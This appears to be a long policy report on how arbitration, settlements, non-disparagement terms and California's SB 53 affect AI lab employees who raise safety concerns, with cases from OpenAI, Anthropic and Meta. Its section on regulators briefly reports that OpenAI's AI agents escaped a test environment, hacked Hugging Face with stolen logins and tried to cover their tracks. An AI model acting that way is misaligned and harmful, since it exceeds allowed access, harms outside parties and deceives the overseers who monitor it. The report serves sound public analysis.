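The best evidence on whether experience itself helps comes from consumer cases. In a preliminary draft, Chandrasekher and Horton analyzed 4,570 awards in disputes between consumers and businesses. Consumers' chance of winning was 21 percentage points lower against the heaviest users of arbitration, such as AT&T, than against businesses with a single case. But once the analysis controlled for the company, an additional arbitration made no detectable difference. AT&T's advantage therefore seems to have come from other characteristics of the company rather than its experience in arbitration.

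That could mean such companies have more money or better lawyers. It could also mean they had learned all they needed about arbitration before the data began in 2010.

If repeat employers win more because of lawyers and money, they should also win more in court. Wintman concludes that the advantage is not unique to arbitration, but had no court data. The conclusion is based on older research about litigation and on finding no effect from repeat pairings of the same employer and arbitrator, so it is plausible but unproven. Nobody has measured whether a given employer's advantage is larger before arbitrators than before judges and juries, which a worker choosing between the two would want to know.

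### Choosing one arbitrator from seven names

OpenAI's terms show how a company could benefit from knowing arbitrators' records even if every arbitrator is honest.

If the company and the worker can't agree on an arbitrator informally, each proposes at least five names. If they still can't agree, JAMS sends both sides a list of seven, and each has ten days to strike every name it finds unacceptable. If one name is left, that person becomes the arbitrator. If several are left, the two sides take turns striking names until one remains, with a coin toss deciding who goes first. If none is left, JAMS sends seven new names, and the two sides take turns striking from the start.

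Suppose the seven arbitrators are honest but differ in how readily they believe an employer's stated reason for firing someone. In a case like the hypothetical researcher's, the arbitrator most skeptical of employees would rule for her 10 percent of the time, the next 20 percent, and so on up to 70 percent. The average is 40 percent.

If both lawyers know these tendencies and take turns, the company strikes the 70, 60 and 50 percent arbitrators and the researcher strikes the 10, 20 and 30. The 40 percent arbitrator gets the case. If only one lawyer knows them, the other can only strike at random:

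| Who knows the arbitrators' tendencies | Researcher's average chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Both sides | 40% |
| Neither side | 40% |
| Only the company | 20% |
| Only the researcher | 60% |

The company has halved her chances without anyone acting improperly. No arbitrator has changed a decision to please it, and both sides could strike the same number of arbitrators.

The first list is riskier for her because it has no limit on strikes. If her lawyer recognizes none of the seven names and strikes nobody, the company can strike six and leave only the 10 percent arbitrator. That lawyer would do better to strike all seven and force the second list, where the company gets only three strikes.

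Real arbitrators' tendencies are harder to discover than this. Awards are mostly private, so a company that has been through 50 hearings has 50 sets of reasons to study, while a worker usually has none. The data California requires arbitration companies to publish helps a little, since the researcher's lawyer could look up all seven names in JAMS's spreadsheet for free. But a short record is a poor guide, because an arbitrator who finds for employees 20 percent of the time still has about an 11 percent chance of ruling against the employee in all of ten cases.

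### Evidence from disputes with stockbrokers

There is good evidence that companies use such knowledge, though the evidence comes from cases brought by consumers, not employees. In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025) studied about 4,700 arbitrations between 1998 and 2019 in which customers accused financial advisers of misconduct. The industry's regulator runs these cases and draws up the lists of possible arbitrators at random, which lets researchers compare the arbitrators chosen for a case with the others on the list.

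The arbitrators differed a great deal. One who was more industry-friendly than average by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less on a typical claim of $240,000. In the 536 cases where the researchers had the full lists of candidates, arbitrators who gave below-average awards were roughly 50 percent more likely to be chosen than those who gave above-average ones. If customers had been as good as companies at striking names from the lists, being industry-friendly would not have affected an arbitrator's chance of being chosen.

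Before 2007, each side could strike any number of arbitrators from the list. A rule change that year limited each side to four strikes from a list of ten, and the companies' advantage in selection then fell by more than half. OpenAI's first list allows unlimited strikes, so it is closer to the old rule.

Knowing whom to strike is only part of the companies' advantage in the economic model that Egan and colleagues built. Arbitrators also want to avoid being struck, because they earn nothing unless they get the case. In the model, each arbitrator believes that some share of the claim, *b*, would be a fair award, but can choose to award a different share, *a*. The arbitrator's expected benefit is:

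P(*a*) × (fee − θ|*a* − *b*|)

P(*a*) is the chance that an arbitrator who would award *a* gets the case, and θ is how much the arbitrator dislikes departing from a fair award. Companies strike the most generous arbitrators from the list and customers strike at random, so P(*a*) falls as *a* rises. An arbitrator can therefore get more work by awarding a little less than seems fair. Arbitrators who cared only about money (θ = 0) would undercut each other until they all gave the lowest awards possible.

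The researchers estimated θ from the 2007 change, after which awards rose by about 5 percentage points of the amount claimed. The estimate implies that an arbitrator would cut an award by one percentage point of the claim for an extra $100 in fees.

On average, customers received 53 percent of what they claimed. The model predicts they would have received 61 percent if neither side had any say in choosing the arbitrator, a difference of about $60,000 per case. About 60 percent of that difference comes from the companies' skill at striking potential arbitrators, and 40 percent from arbitrators competing for work.

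The 40 percent is less certain than the evidence on striking, because the data can show only that one arbitrator is harsher than another. The claim that all of them are harsher than they think fair depends on the model. If the model is right, even a good lawyer can't fully protect a customer, because the arbitrators who remain after the lawyer strikes the worst names have also adjusted their awards to please companies.

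In the model, some popular reforms would backfire. Doubling arbitrators' fees would lower the average award by 6 percentage points of the claim, because arbitrators would compete harder for each case. Giving both sides more strikes would also hurt customers, because only the companies know how to use them. A longer list with the same number of strikes would help customers, because the company could remove a smaller share of the generous arbitrators.

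Employees are probably less helpless than these customers. Three-quarters of the employees in Colvin's data had lawyers, and lawyers can learn arbitrators' records too. Brokerage customers with specialist lawyers got arbitrators whose awards were about 8 percentage points more generous than those of the arbitrators unrepresented customers got. But the gap in Colvin's data remained even for employees with lawyers, who won 14.7 percent of decided cases in repeat pairings and 24.4 percent in other cases.

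The financial incentive may be stronger in employment cases. The fee in the model is $1,200 per case, while the mean arbitration fee in Colvin's decided cases was $11,070, and the employer nearly always paid all of it. However, a retired judge with a full calendar may not care whether one company hires them again.

### Few labs, but the same law firms

Applying these findings to AI labs takes some guesswork. Only a few companies build frontier models, and each probably has few employment arbitrations, because most disputes settle or never start. Colvin counts an employer with two cases in five years as a repeat employer, the same as a retail chain with hundreds, but a lab with two cases has hardly more experience than a lab with one. Colvin and Gough estimate that an employee's odds of winning are only about 1 percent lower against an employer with five cases than against an employer with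 one.

A lab's law firm may matter more than how often the lab itself has arbitrated. A large firm that defends employers might appear before the same JAMS arbitrators many times a year for different clients. A lab that hired such a firm would have the benefit of its knowledge of those arbitrators even in the lab's first arbitration. An arbitrator hoping for more work would also have more reason to please the firm than the lab, because the firm has many more cases to offer.

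The existing studies would record the lab as a one-time employer, so they would miss any advantage it gained from hiring a law firm that often appears before the same arbitrator. The California disclosures name the worker's lawyer but not the company's, so researchers can't use them to check whether some defense firms do unusually well before particular arbitrators. Adding the company's law firm to the disclosures would make that possible.

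The arbitration company may matter too. The main employment studies all use American Arbitration Association cases, but OpenAI's terms name JAMS. In a 2014 survey of employees' lawyers that the Economic Policy Institute describes, the association had handled 50 percent of their latest arbitrations and JAMS 20 percent. Another 15 percent had no arbitration company, which OpenAI's terms also allow. Nobody knows whether repeat employers have a larger or smaller advantage in arbitrations run by JAMS or by no company.

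A study of the labs alone would take many years. A researcher would need roughly 130 decided cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a gap as large as the one Colvin found between repeat and one-time employers.

The hypothetical researcher can still learn something about her arbitrator, because OpenAI's terms require the arbitrator to disclose any past or present relationship with either side or its representatives. That should include earlier cases with the company's law firm. California law also generally lets a party disqualify a proposed arbitrator within 15 days of receiving the disclosure.

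A court may overturn an award if the arbitrator did not disclose a connection to one side. In *Monster Energy v. City Beverages* (2019), the Ninth Circuit threw out a JAMS award in Monster's favor because the arbitrator had not disclosed that he was a part-owner of JAMS, which had handled 97 arbitrations for Monster in five years. So the researcher's lawyer should ask how many cases the lab and its law firm have brought to JAMS, and how many they have had before this arbitrator.

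## Settlements, confidentiality terms and orders not to speak

The choice of arbitrator matters only if a claim reaches a decision, and most claims settle first. A settlement is a contract, and an employer that pays to end a case often uses the same contract to require the worker's silence.

### What the worker signs

In a release of claims, the worker gives up the right to sue over what has already happened. A confidentiality term forbids the worker to disclose certain information, which may be only the size of the payment or may include the events behind the dispute. A non-disparagement term forbids criticism of the company, even if the criticism is true and already public.

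Suppose the hypothetical researcher signs one of these terms without the others:

| What she wants to do | Release | Confidentiality term covering the payment and the events | Non-disparagement term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sue again over the firing | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tell a friend how much the company paid | Allowed | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| Tell a reporter about her warning | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden, if it makes the company look bad |
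| Criticize the company's next published safety report | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

OpenAI's arbitration terms let workers talk about a retaliation claim, but a later settlement can bar them from doing so. Outsiders may then never hear of a claim that was in arbitration. If Devin Kim settled with xAI, his allegations would stay in the court's file, but he might have to stop answering questions about them.

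### Reports to government that a contract cannot block

None of these terms can lawfully stop the researcher from reporting a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from communicating with the commission's staff about such a violation. Prohibited actions include enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement.

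The rule protects former employees and applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing workers give up any SEC whistleblower reward. The commission doesn't have to prove that the wording silenced anyone. It brought its first case under the rule in 2015, against the contractor KBR, and knew of no one whom KBR's agreement had stopped from reporting to it.

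But the rule gives workers no right to sue, so they depend on the commission to enforce it. It also covers only securities violations, so, as under SOX, the researcher's warning about the virus would not be enough by itself. Other laws fill part of the gap:

| Law | What it protects | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's section 1102.5 | An employee's report of suspected lawbreaking to a government agency | It does not cover a lawful danger |
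| SB 53's section 1107.1 | A covered employee's report of a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority | It may not cover a contract that someone signs after losing the job |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 | Giving a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report suspected lawbreaking | It gives immunity under trade secret law, not expressly under a contract |

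The Labor Department also rejects SOX settlements that would stop a worker from giving information to the government. None of these laws gives the researcher a general right to tell a journalist.

### California's limits on secret settlements

California's main law against secret settlements does not cover retaliation over AI safety. In employment cases, Section 1001 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which the Silenced No More Act widened in 2022, voids settlement terms that hide the facts of claims about harassment, discrimination, or retaliation for reporting either one. It applies only after the worker has filed a lawsuit or an agency complaint, and it lets the parties keep the settlement amount secret.

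Section 12964.5 of the Government Code may help the researcher more. It bars an employer from using an agreement "related to an employee's separation from employment" to hide information about unlawful acts in the workplace, including any conduct the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful.

Under that wording, she could probably say that the company had illegally fired her for a safety email. She could also describe a breach of its published safety framework, because SB 53 makes such a breach unlawful for the largest developers. She would have more trouble disclosing how the model answered her questions about the virus, because building such a model may not break any law and the section lets employers protect confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts.

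It is less clear whether section 12964.5 covers a settlement she signs a year after the firing. The section exempts negotiated settlements of claims under California's employment discrimination law. Her safety claim arises under the Labor Code, so the exemption's text does not cover it. The company could still argue that a contract to end a lawsuit is not "related to" her separation. The Legislature could remove the doubt by adding claims under sections 1102.5 and 1107.1 to those that section 1001 lists.

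### What silence is worth in an invented negotiation

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much the researcher could get for keeping quiet. To isolate the effect of publicity, it assumes that she would receive $800,000 on average in either forum, after allowing for the chance that she loses. It ignores taxes and orders to pay the other side's lawyers.

The least she should accept is the expected award minus the legal costs she would save by settling. The most the lab should pay is the expected award plus its own saved legal costs and whatever it would pay to avoid disclosure.

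| | Arbitration | Court, before she files | Court, just after she files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected award | $800,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Her remaining legal costs | $150,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| The lab's remaining legal costs | $350,000 | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| What the lab would pay to avoid disclosure | $200,000 | $1,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Least she should accept | $650,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
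| Most the lab should pay | $1,350,000 | $3,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Midpoint | $1,000,000 | $1,750,000 | $1,250,000 |

Before she files in court, the lab would pay $1 million to keep her complaint out of the public file and another $500,000 to prevent later disclosure of emails and testimony. Once she files, the lab would no longer pay the first $1 million. If the two sides split these amounts evenly, filing costs her $500,000. The complaint is therefore worth most to her before she files it, which gives both sides a reason to settle before the public learns anything.

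A demand for arbitration is private, so sending one doesn't change the range in the same way. The lab would still pay $200,000 to keep her from talking to a reporter.

Evidence can raise the price again. Suppose her lawyers obtain an executive's email that raises the expected award to $1.5 million, and each side has yet to spend half of its legal costs. In court, where the email might soon appear in a public motion, the lab might pay an extra $2 million to avoid disclosure. The settlement range would then be $1.35 million to $3.85 million. In arbitration, if the lab still valued silence at $200,000, the range would be $1.425 million to $1.875 million.

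Her lawyer can send the lab a draft complaint and offer to settle before filing it. But offering not to report a crime in return for money can be extortion, as the California Supreme Court held about a lawyer's demand letter in *Flatley v. Mauro* (2006). California's ethics rules also forbid lawyers from threatening criminal or administrative charges to gain an advantage in a civil dispute.

The researcher may also value her freedom to speak. If it is worth more to her than her silence is worth to the lab, they should settle without a silence term. But neither has to consider what the information is worth to the model's users or to a regulator, so a settlement can benefit both of them and still harm others.

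### OpenAI's exit agreements

Before there was any claim to settle, OpenAI used to get departing employees to stay silent by threatening their vested equity, the ownership stake they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years and resigned in April 2024. The company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Kokotajlo's later statement that the paperwork and the company's messages made clear he would lose his vested equity within 60 days if he refused. He refused anyway. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth, and news outlets estimated it at $1.7 million to $2 million.

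Few outsiders could have known about these terms, because signers could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. OpenAI appears to have made vested equity depend on signing since 2017. Kokotajlo could disclose the terms because he had never accepted them, although he still owed OpenAI the duty of confidentiality he took on when he joined.

He mentioned his refusal in an online comment on May 11, 2024. Six days later Vox published an investigation, and OpenAI contacted him within three hours. On May 18 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. Altman apologized and said he hadn't known about the provisions that allowed the company to do so. Vox then reported evidence that the company's leaders, including Altman, had approved those provisions.

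OpenAI told former employees that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their non-disparagement duties unless those duties were mutual. AIWI reports that five people have said publicly that OpenAI released them. A post on the forum LessWrong estimated that more than 500 may have signed. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the reversal to press coverage and say the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

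Leopold Aschenbrenner was a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. He says the company fired him after he gave its board a memo about poor security. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information. In thezvi's retelling of Aschenbrenner's account, he was about to receive equity worth close to $1 million, and OpenAI offered it to him if he signed the exit documents. He declined. The offer was closer to ordinary severance than Kokotajlo's case was, since Aschenbrenner had not yet earned the equity, but it could still have bought the silence of someone with a possible retaliation claim.

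In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement terms against people who raise concerns about risk, and not to retaliate against workers who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

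Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected to the second request. He argued that disclosing a lab's secrets could be dangerous however good the motive, and that the letter would let safety staff decide for themselves when to do it. He would have accepted a narrower policy on discussing risk without disclosing confidential material. His objection supports keeping some confidentiality terms, but not non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism even when it reveals no secrets.

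In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke federal whistleblower law. They said the company had required employees to give up whistleblower rewards and to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. If the agreements said that, they would be hard to reconcile with Rule 21F-17. Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements that month, and Senator Chuck Grassley asked in August about any SEC investigation. The SEC has not announced any result.

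### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise now

OpenAI said in 2024 that it would remove non-disparagement terms from its standard exit agreement. In its Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024 and expanded in January 2026, OpenAI bans retaliation and says employees may report to government agencies such as the SEC. AIWI warns that this ban may be a voluntary promise that workers cannot enforce.

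Anthropic had similar terms in its standard severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since June 1. He also said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the old agreements against those raising safety concerns.

The January 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index scored companies on whether they had said publicly that such agreements could not block safety whistleblowing. Anthropic received 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta and xAI zero. A zero means the company has disclosed no such protection, though its contracts could still include one.

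The companies' promises about standard exit papers may not help the researcher, because a settlement of her retaliation claim would be an individually negotiated contract. Neither company has clearly ruled out a non-disparagement term in such a settlement.

### The order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams's case shows how an old severance agreement can lead to an order not to speak. Facebook, now Meta, fired her as director of global public policy in 2017, and she then signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement term and an arbitration clause. Meta says she received $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

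In March 2025 she was about to publish *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses Meta's executives of sexual harassment and other misconduct. Meta asked for emergency arbitration on March 7, and the arbitrator issued an order on March 12, a day after the book came out. Selendy Gay's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which her lawyers filed in court, says that the order told her to:

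- make no "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta;
- stop promoting the book, on a tour or in any other way;
- stop publishing or distributing it, as far as she could control that;
- stop repeating earlier critical comments, and retract them.

The order forbids disparaging comments whether or not she believes them to be true, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. It also applies to her lawyers.

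The emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, found that Meta had "established a likelihood of success on the merits", KQED reported. He did not decide whether the book was accurate or make a final ruling on whether she had broken her contract. He heard no argument from her side because she did not attend the hearing. Her lawyers say Meta sent the notice to an old email address. Meta told KQED that the book contained false accusations and that it had fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior". She says her reviews were above average.

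The order could not stop the publisher, which had never signed the severance agreement. Macmillan told Fortune (2025) that the order neither affected it nor mentioned the book's claims. Meta's communications director posted a link to the order, and the book became a bestseller.

Wynn-Williams asked Gowen to lift the order, and he refused on March 31. According to Selendy Gay, he suggested that she "is not permitted to engage in informal discussions with legislators", because they might repeat her allegations in public. Nine days later she testified at a public hearing of a Senate subcommittee. The order didn't prevent formal testimony, but it may have discouraged the private conversations in which a legislator's staff learn what to ask. Gowen's reported reasoning is hard to reconcile with SOX, which protects employees who report shareholder fraud to a member of Congress.

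In arbitration, Meta is also seeking $50,000 for each breach of the non-disparagement term, along with other damages and her profits from sales connected with the breaches. In March 2026 it asked a second arbitrator, who is hearing the main case, to penalize her for appearing at events in Britain. She said she had told the organizers that she couldn't discuss Meta or the book.

The second arbitrator warned that she would break the order by choosing to appear where she should know the book was on sale and her presence would probably increase sales. When her lawyers asked how this applied to the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales, he declined to give specific guidance. She sat on stage there in silence. Meta asked for further penalties, citing press reports that sales had risen. Her lawyers say she also felt unable to commit to a talk on artificial intelligence at the University of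 Michigan.

On June 25, 2026, Sarah Wynn-Williams sued Meta in federal court in northern California. According to Fortune (2026), the complaint, Selendy Gay's *Sarah Wynn-Williams v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), challenges the severance agreement, which she says she signed under duress. Her motion asks the judge to cancel the order and halt the arbitration.

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private arbitrators, so her lawyers rely on an American Arbitration Association rule that lets an arbitrator grant only relief that a court could have granted. They argue that no court could have banned so much speech before deciding whether it was unlawful. In *Trump v. Trump* (2020), a New York judge refused to block Mary Trump's memoir about her family even though she had signed a confidentiality term in an earlier settlement. That decision does not bind a California court, and Meta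 can reply that people may give up some of their freedom to speak in exchange for money.

Timing may be a bigger problem, because she sued more than 15 months after the order and the federal deadline for challenging an award is three months. She could argue that the deadline doesn't fit a temporary order that the arbitrator keeps applying in new ways. But judges usually wait for a final decision before they review an arbitration, so calling the order temporary could also hurt her case.

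Her other main argument relies on the 2022 act on sexual harassment disputes, which covers only agreements made before the dispute. Her lawyers say the present dispute is about her recent disclosures, eight years after the agreement. Meta could answer that the alleged harassment happened before she signed.

A judge heard arguments in August, and the second arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October. By early December, no news report had mentioned a decision from either. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the emergency order was still in force almost 21 months after an arbitrator issued it.

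## What regulators and the public learn about lab safety

A worker who has to arbitrate her firing can still report the danger that led to it. The hypothetical researcher could tell California's attorney general that the model gives useful answers about growing a virus, and a week later send her former employer a private demand for arbitration. The attorney general would look at the model while the arbitrator looked only at why the company fired her, and neither would necessarily learn what the other knew.

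### What reaches California officials

Under SB 53, employees can warn the attorney general of catastrophic risks, while companies must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES). According to LawAI, companies usually have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send OES quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

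| Information | Who receives it | What a stranger can read |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's report to the attorney general | The attorney general, who may pass it to the governor, the legislature, or state and federal agencies | From 2027, an anonymized annual summary |
| Her anonymous report through the company's internal channel | The company, whose board gets an update every quarter | Nothing |
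| The company's report of a critical safety incident | OES | From 2027, an anonymized annual summary |
| The company's quarterly risk summary | OES | Nothing |
| Her demand for arbitration | The company and the arbitrator | At most a line in the arbitration company's data |

SB 53 exempts the first, third and fourth of these from the California Public Records Act. A reporter can ask OSHA for a closed whistleblower file, but has no similar right to see a safety report held by the state.

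The state may learn about the virus problem only from someone like the researcher. Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that a lab has to assess catastrophic risk, but before harm occurs it need not report the specifics of a risk or update its assessment when it discovers a new one.

Even a serious event may not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The best argument that OpenAI was required to report the break-in is that SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this materially increases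 catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks that summer (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026), but a company and a regulator could easily disagree about whether that raised the risk of a catastrophe.

Officials who receive a warning may not be able to act on it. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and that OES has no clear power to make a company change its practices. Officials may also lack the expertise to understand the warning. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier lab employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. A charity for AI whistleblowers ran the survey, so the respondents may have been unusually worried, but the unanimous result is still concerning. The attorney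 general's office has said it is hiring an AI expert.

### The annual summaries

From January 1, 2027, OES must produce an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must produce one on reports from covered employees. Both must use "anonymized and aggregated" information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general must also protect the employees' confidentiality.

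An entry based on the researcher's warning might therefore say that the office had reviewed six reports, two of them about biological weapons. Readers would learn that someone with safety duties was worried enough to go to the state, which is more than outsiders know now, but they would not learn which model she meant, whether she was right, or what the company did.

Aggregation is difficult with so few companies. In January 2026, LawAI could name only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. There are certainly more now, but officials could still reasonably fear that any detail would identify a company, and could reduce the summary to a few totals.

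The summaries also don't have to mention retaliation. If the researcher reported the danger and lost her job, the attorney general's summary could count her report without mentioning the firing. The summary might leave out a product engineer who reported a breach of the company's safety framework, because the law requires totals only for covered employees.

### Federal and European regulators

OSHA sends the Securities and Exchange Commission a copy of every SOX complaint, and the commission can ask for any later document in the case and submit its own views to the judge. This is the only existing arrangement through which a regulator reliably learns of a retaliation claim, but it is of limited use for AI safety. The commission would want to know whether the company misled investors about testing the model, and might have little interest in whether the model was dangerous. No federal agency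 has established authority over catastrophic AI risk, so OSHA has no obvious AI regulator to notify.

SB 53 protects covered employees who warn a "federal authority", but does not define the term. LawAI cautions that it may not include members of Congress.

The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models in the European Union, opened a whistleblowing channel in November 2025 that accepts anonymous reports. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders may prefer this channel if no American agency has the expertise to understand them. European protection against retaliation probably would not help someone fired by an American company in San Francisco.

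### How lawsuits inform outsiders

Regulators may receive a warning about lab safety, but the public usually needs another source of information. The legal scholar Roy Shapira argues that lawsuits are one of the best sources. For *Law as Source* (2018), he interviewed 40 veteran reporters and examined two decades of prize-winning investigations. He found that journalists relied heavily on court documents and other legal records.

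*Mandatory Arbitration and the Market for Reputation* (Shapira, 2019) argues that arbitration weakens managers' incentive to behave well because it keeps evidence private. When something goes wrong at a company, outsiders see the bad result but can't tell whether it came from bad luck, a careless employee or a decision by management. Evidence from a lawsuit can show who knew what, and when. Customers, investors and job applicants then have a better reason to avoid the company, or to trust it again. Managers who expect this have a reason to behave well even when the likely damages are small.

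This seems especially relevant to AI labs, since a lab can afford almost any employment award but needs to recruit scarce researchers and keep its customers' trust. The Hugging Face break-in is a good example of Shapira's problem, because anyone could learn that the agents had escaped, but not whether managers had ignored a warning. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), *The New York Times* reported on September 29 that executives, to keep releases on schedule, had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing. The public learned this from the press, without a trial.

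Lawsuits can also mislead, because a plaintiff's lawyer chooses the worst emails and a settlement can leave an accusation on file forever with no answer. Shapira's argument works best for the minority of cases that reach summary judgment or trial.

### The claims that workers never file

Arbitration agreements may also keep workers from bringing claims at all. In *The Black Hole of Mandatory Arbitration* (2018), Cynthia Estlund, a law professor at New York University, compared the number of arbitrations with the number expected if workers bound to arbitrate brought claims as often as workers who could sue.

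According to Colvin's report for the Economic Policy Institute, about 60.1 million American workers had to arbitrate disputes with their employers, but they brought only about 5,758 cases a year, or one for every 10,400 workers. If they had filed claims as often as other workers did in federal and state courts, they would have brought between 206,000 and 468,000 a year. On those figures, at least 97 percent of the expected claims were not brought.

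The estimate is rough. State courts don't count employment cases consistently, and employers that require arbitration may differ from those that don't. Some of the missing claims may have settled after a lawyer's letter. The estimate also predates lawyers filing thousands of arbitrations at once against companies such as Uber. But modest errors can't explain the gap. Even if the lower estimate were ten times too high, there would still be more than three expected claims for every actual one.

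Estlund's explanation is that lawyers turn down cases they would have to arbitrate. This should affect a shop assistant more than an AI researcher with $3 million of stock at stake, because lawyers will want the researcher's case anyway. Her less wealthy colleagues, such as a data worker who notices the same dangerous answers, could have more trouble finding a lawyer.

### Does publicity change behavior?

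The 2022 act on sexual harassment disputes should provide a test, since it freed one group of workers from arbitration but not most others. The simplest figures to check are harassment charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination. The act took effect in March 2022, about halfway through the agency's fiscal year.

| Fiscal year | All EEOC charges | Sexual harassment charges | Share of all charges |
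|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 76,418 | 7,609 | 10.0% |
| 2021 | 61,331 | 5,581 | 9.1% |
| 2022 | 73,485 | 6,201 | 8.4% |
| 2023 | 81,055 | 7,732 | 9.5% |

Harassment charges rose by 39 percent from 2021 to 2023, but all charges rose by 32 percent. Harassment's share of all charges was higher in 2018, after the #MeToo movement and before the act. The charges are also a poor measure of the act's effect, because an arbitration agreement never stopped anyone from going to the EEOC. Even a real change would be hard to attribute to the arbitration rule, because the Speak Out Act, which became law in December 2022, limited confidentiality agreements about harassment signed before a dispute. A convincing study would compare employers that had required arbitration with similar employers that had not, before and after March 2022.

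The evidence on publicity in general is better. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson studied OSHA's practice of issuing a press release when the penalty for a workplace safety violation exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. He compared what happened around employers just above and just below the cutoff, who were otherwise similar. After a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry had 73 percent fewer violations. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the improvement from one press release.

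Jonas Heese and colleagues (2022) studied the opposite change, the closure of local newspapers. After a closure, local facilities of listed companies committed 1.1 percent more violations and paid 15 percent more in penalties. The small rise in violations suggests that most facilities did not behave very differently, though the violations may have become more serious.

One study suggests that a claim can matter even if the public never hears of it. Jaron Wilde (2017) obtained records of employees' whistleblower complaints to OSHA under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The accused companies became less likely to misreport their finances and less aggressive about avoiding tax, and the change lasted at least two years. OSHA doesn't publish these complaints, so the companies may have been reacting to the regulator or to their own investigations. Some would probably have improved anyway after an unusually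 bad year.

None of these studies concerns arbitration or AI, and they measured violations of fairly clear rules. Few rules define a safe model, so publicity might lead a lab to test more carefully, or only to put less in writing. Still, Johnson's result suggests that publicity can do more than embarrass a company.

### The three researchers OpenAI fired

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had also let METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, a safety research organization, examine its internal records for six days.

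OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

A week later each of the three gave their own account on X:

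| | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say they were given | Their reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody gave him details or put anything in writing |
| Balesni | The break-in investigation, and commitments to keep models open to monitoring | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
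| Wang | Program manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal |

The three also published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leaders on October 8, asking the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, let outside auditors work inside the company, and keep an open culture. They denied leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to the technology news site *The Information*. They feared OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR, and said colleagues were now afraid to speak.

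OpenAI answered the next day that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported. The company called the researchers' conduct a breach of trust, and told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. Forlini reported that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons. METR declined to comment.

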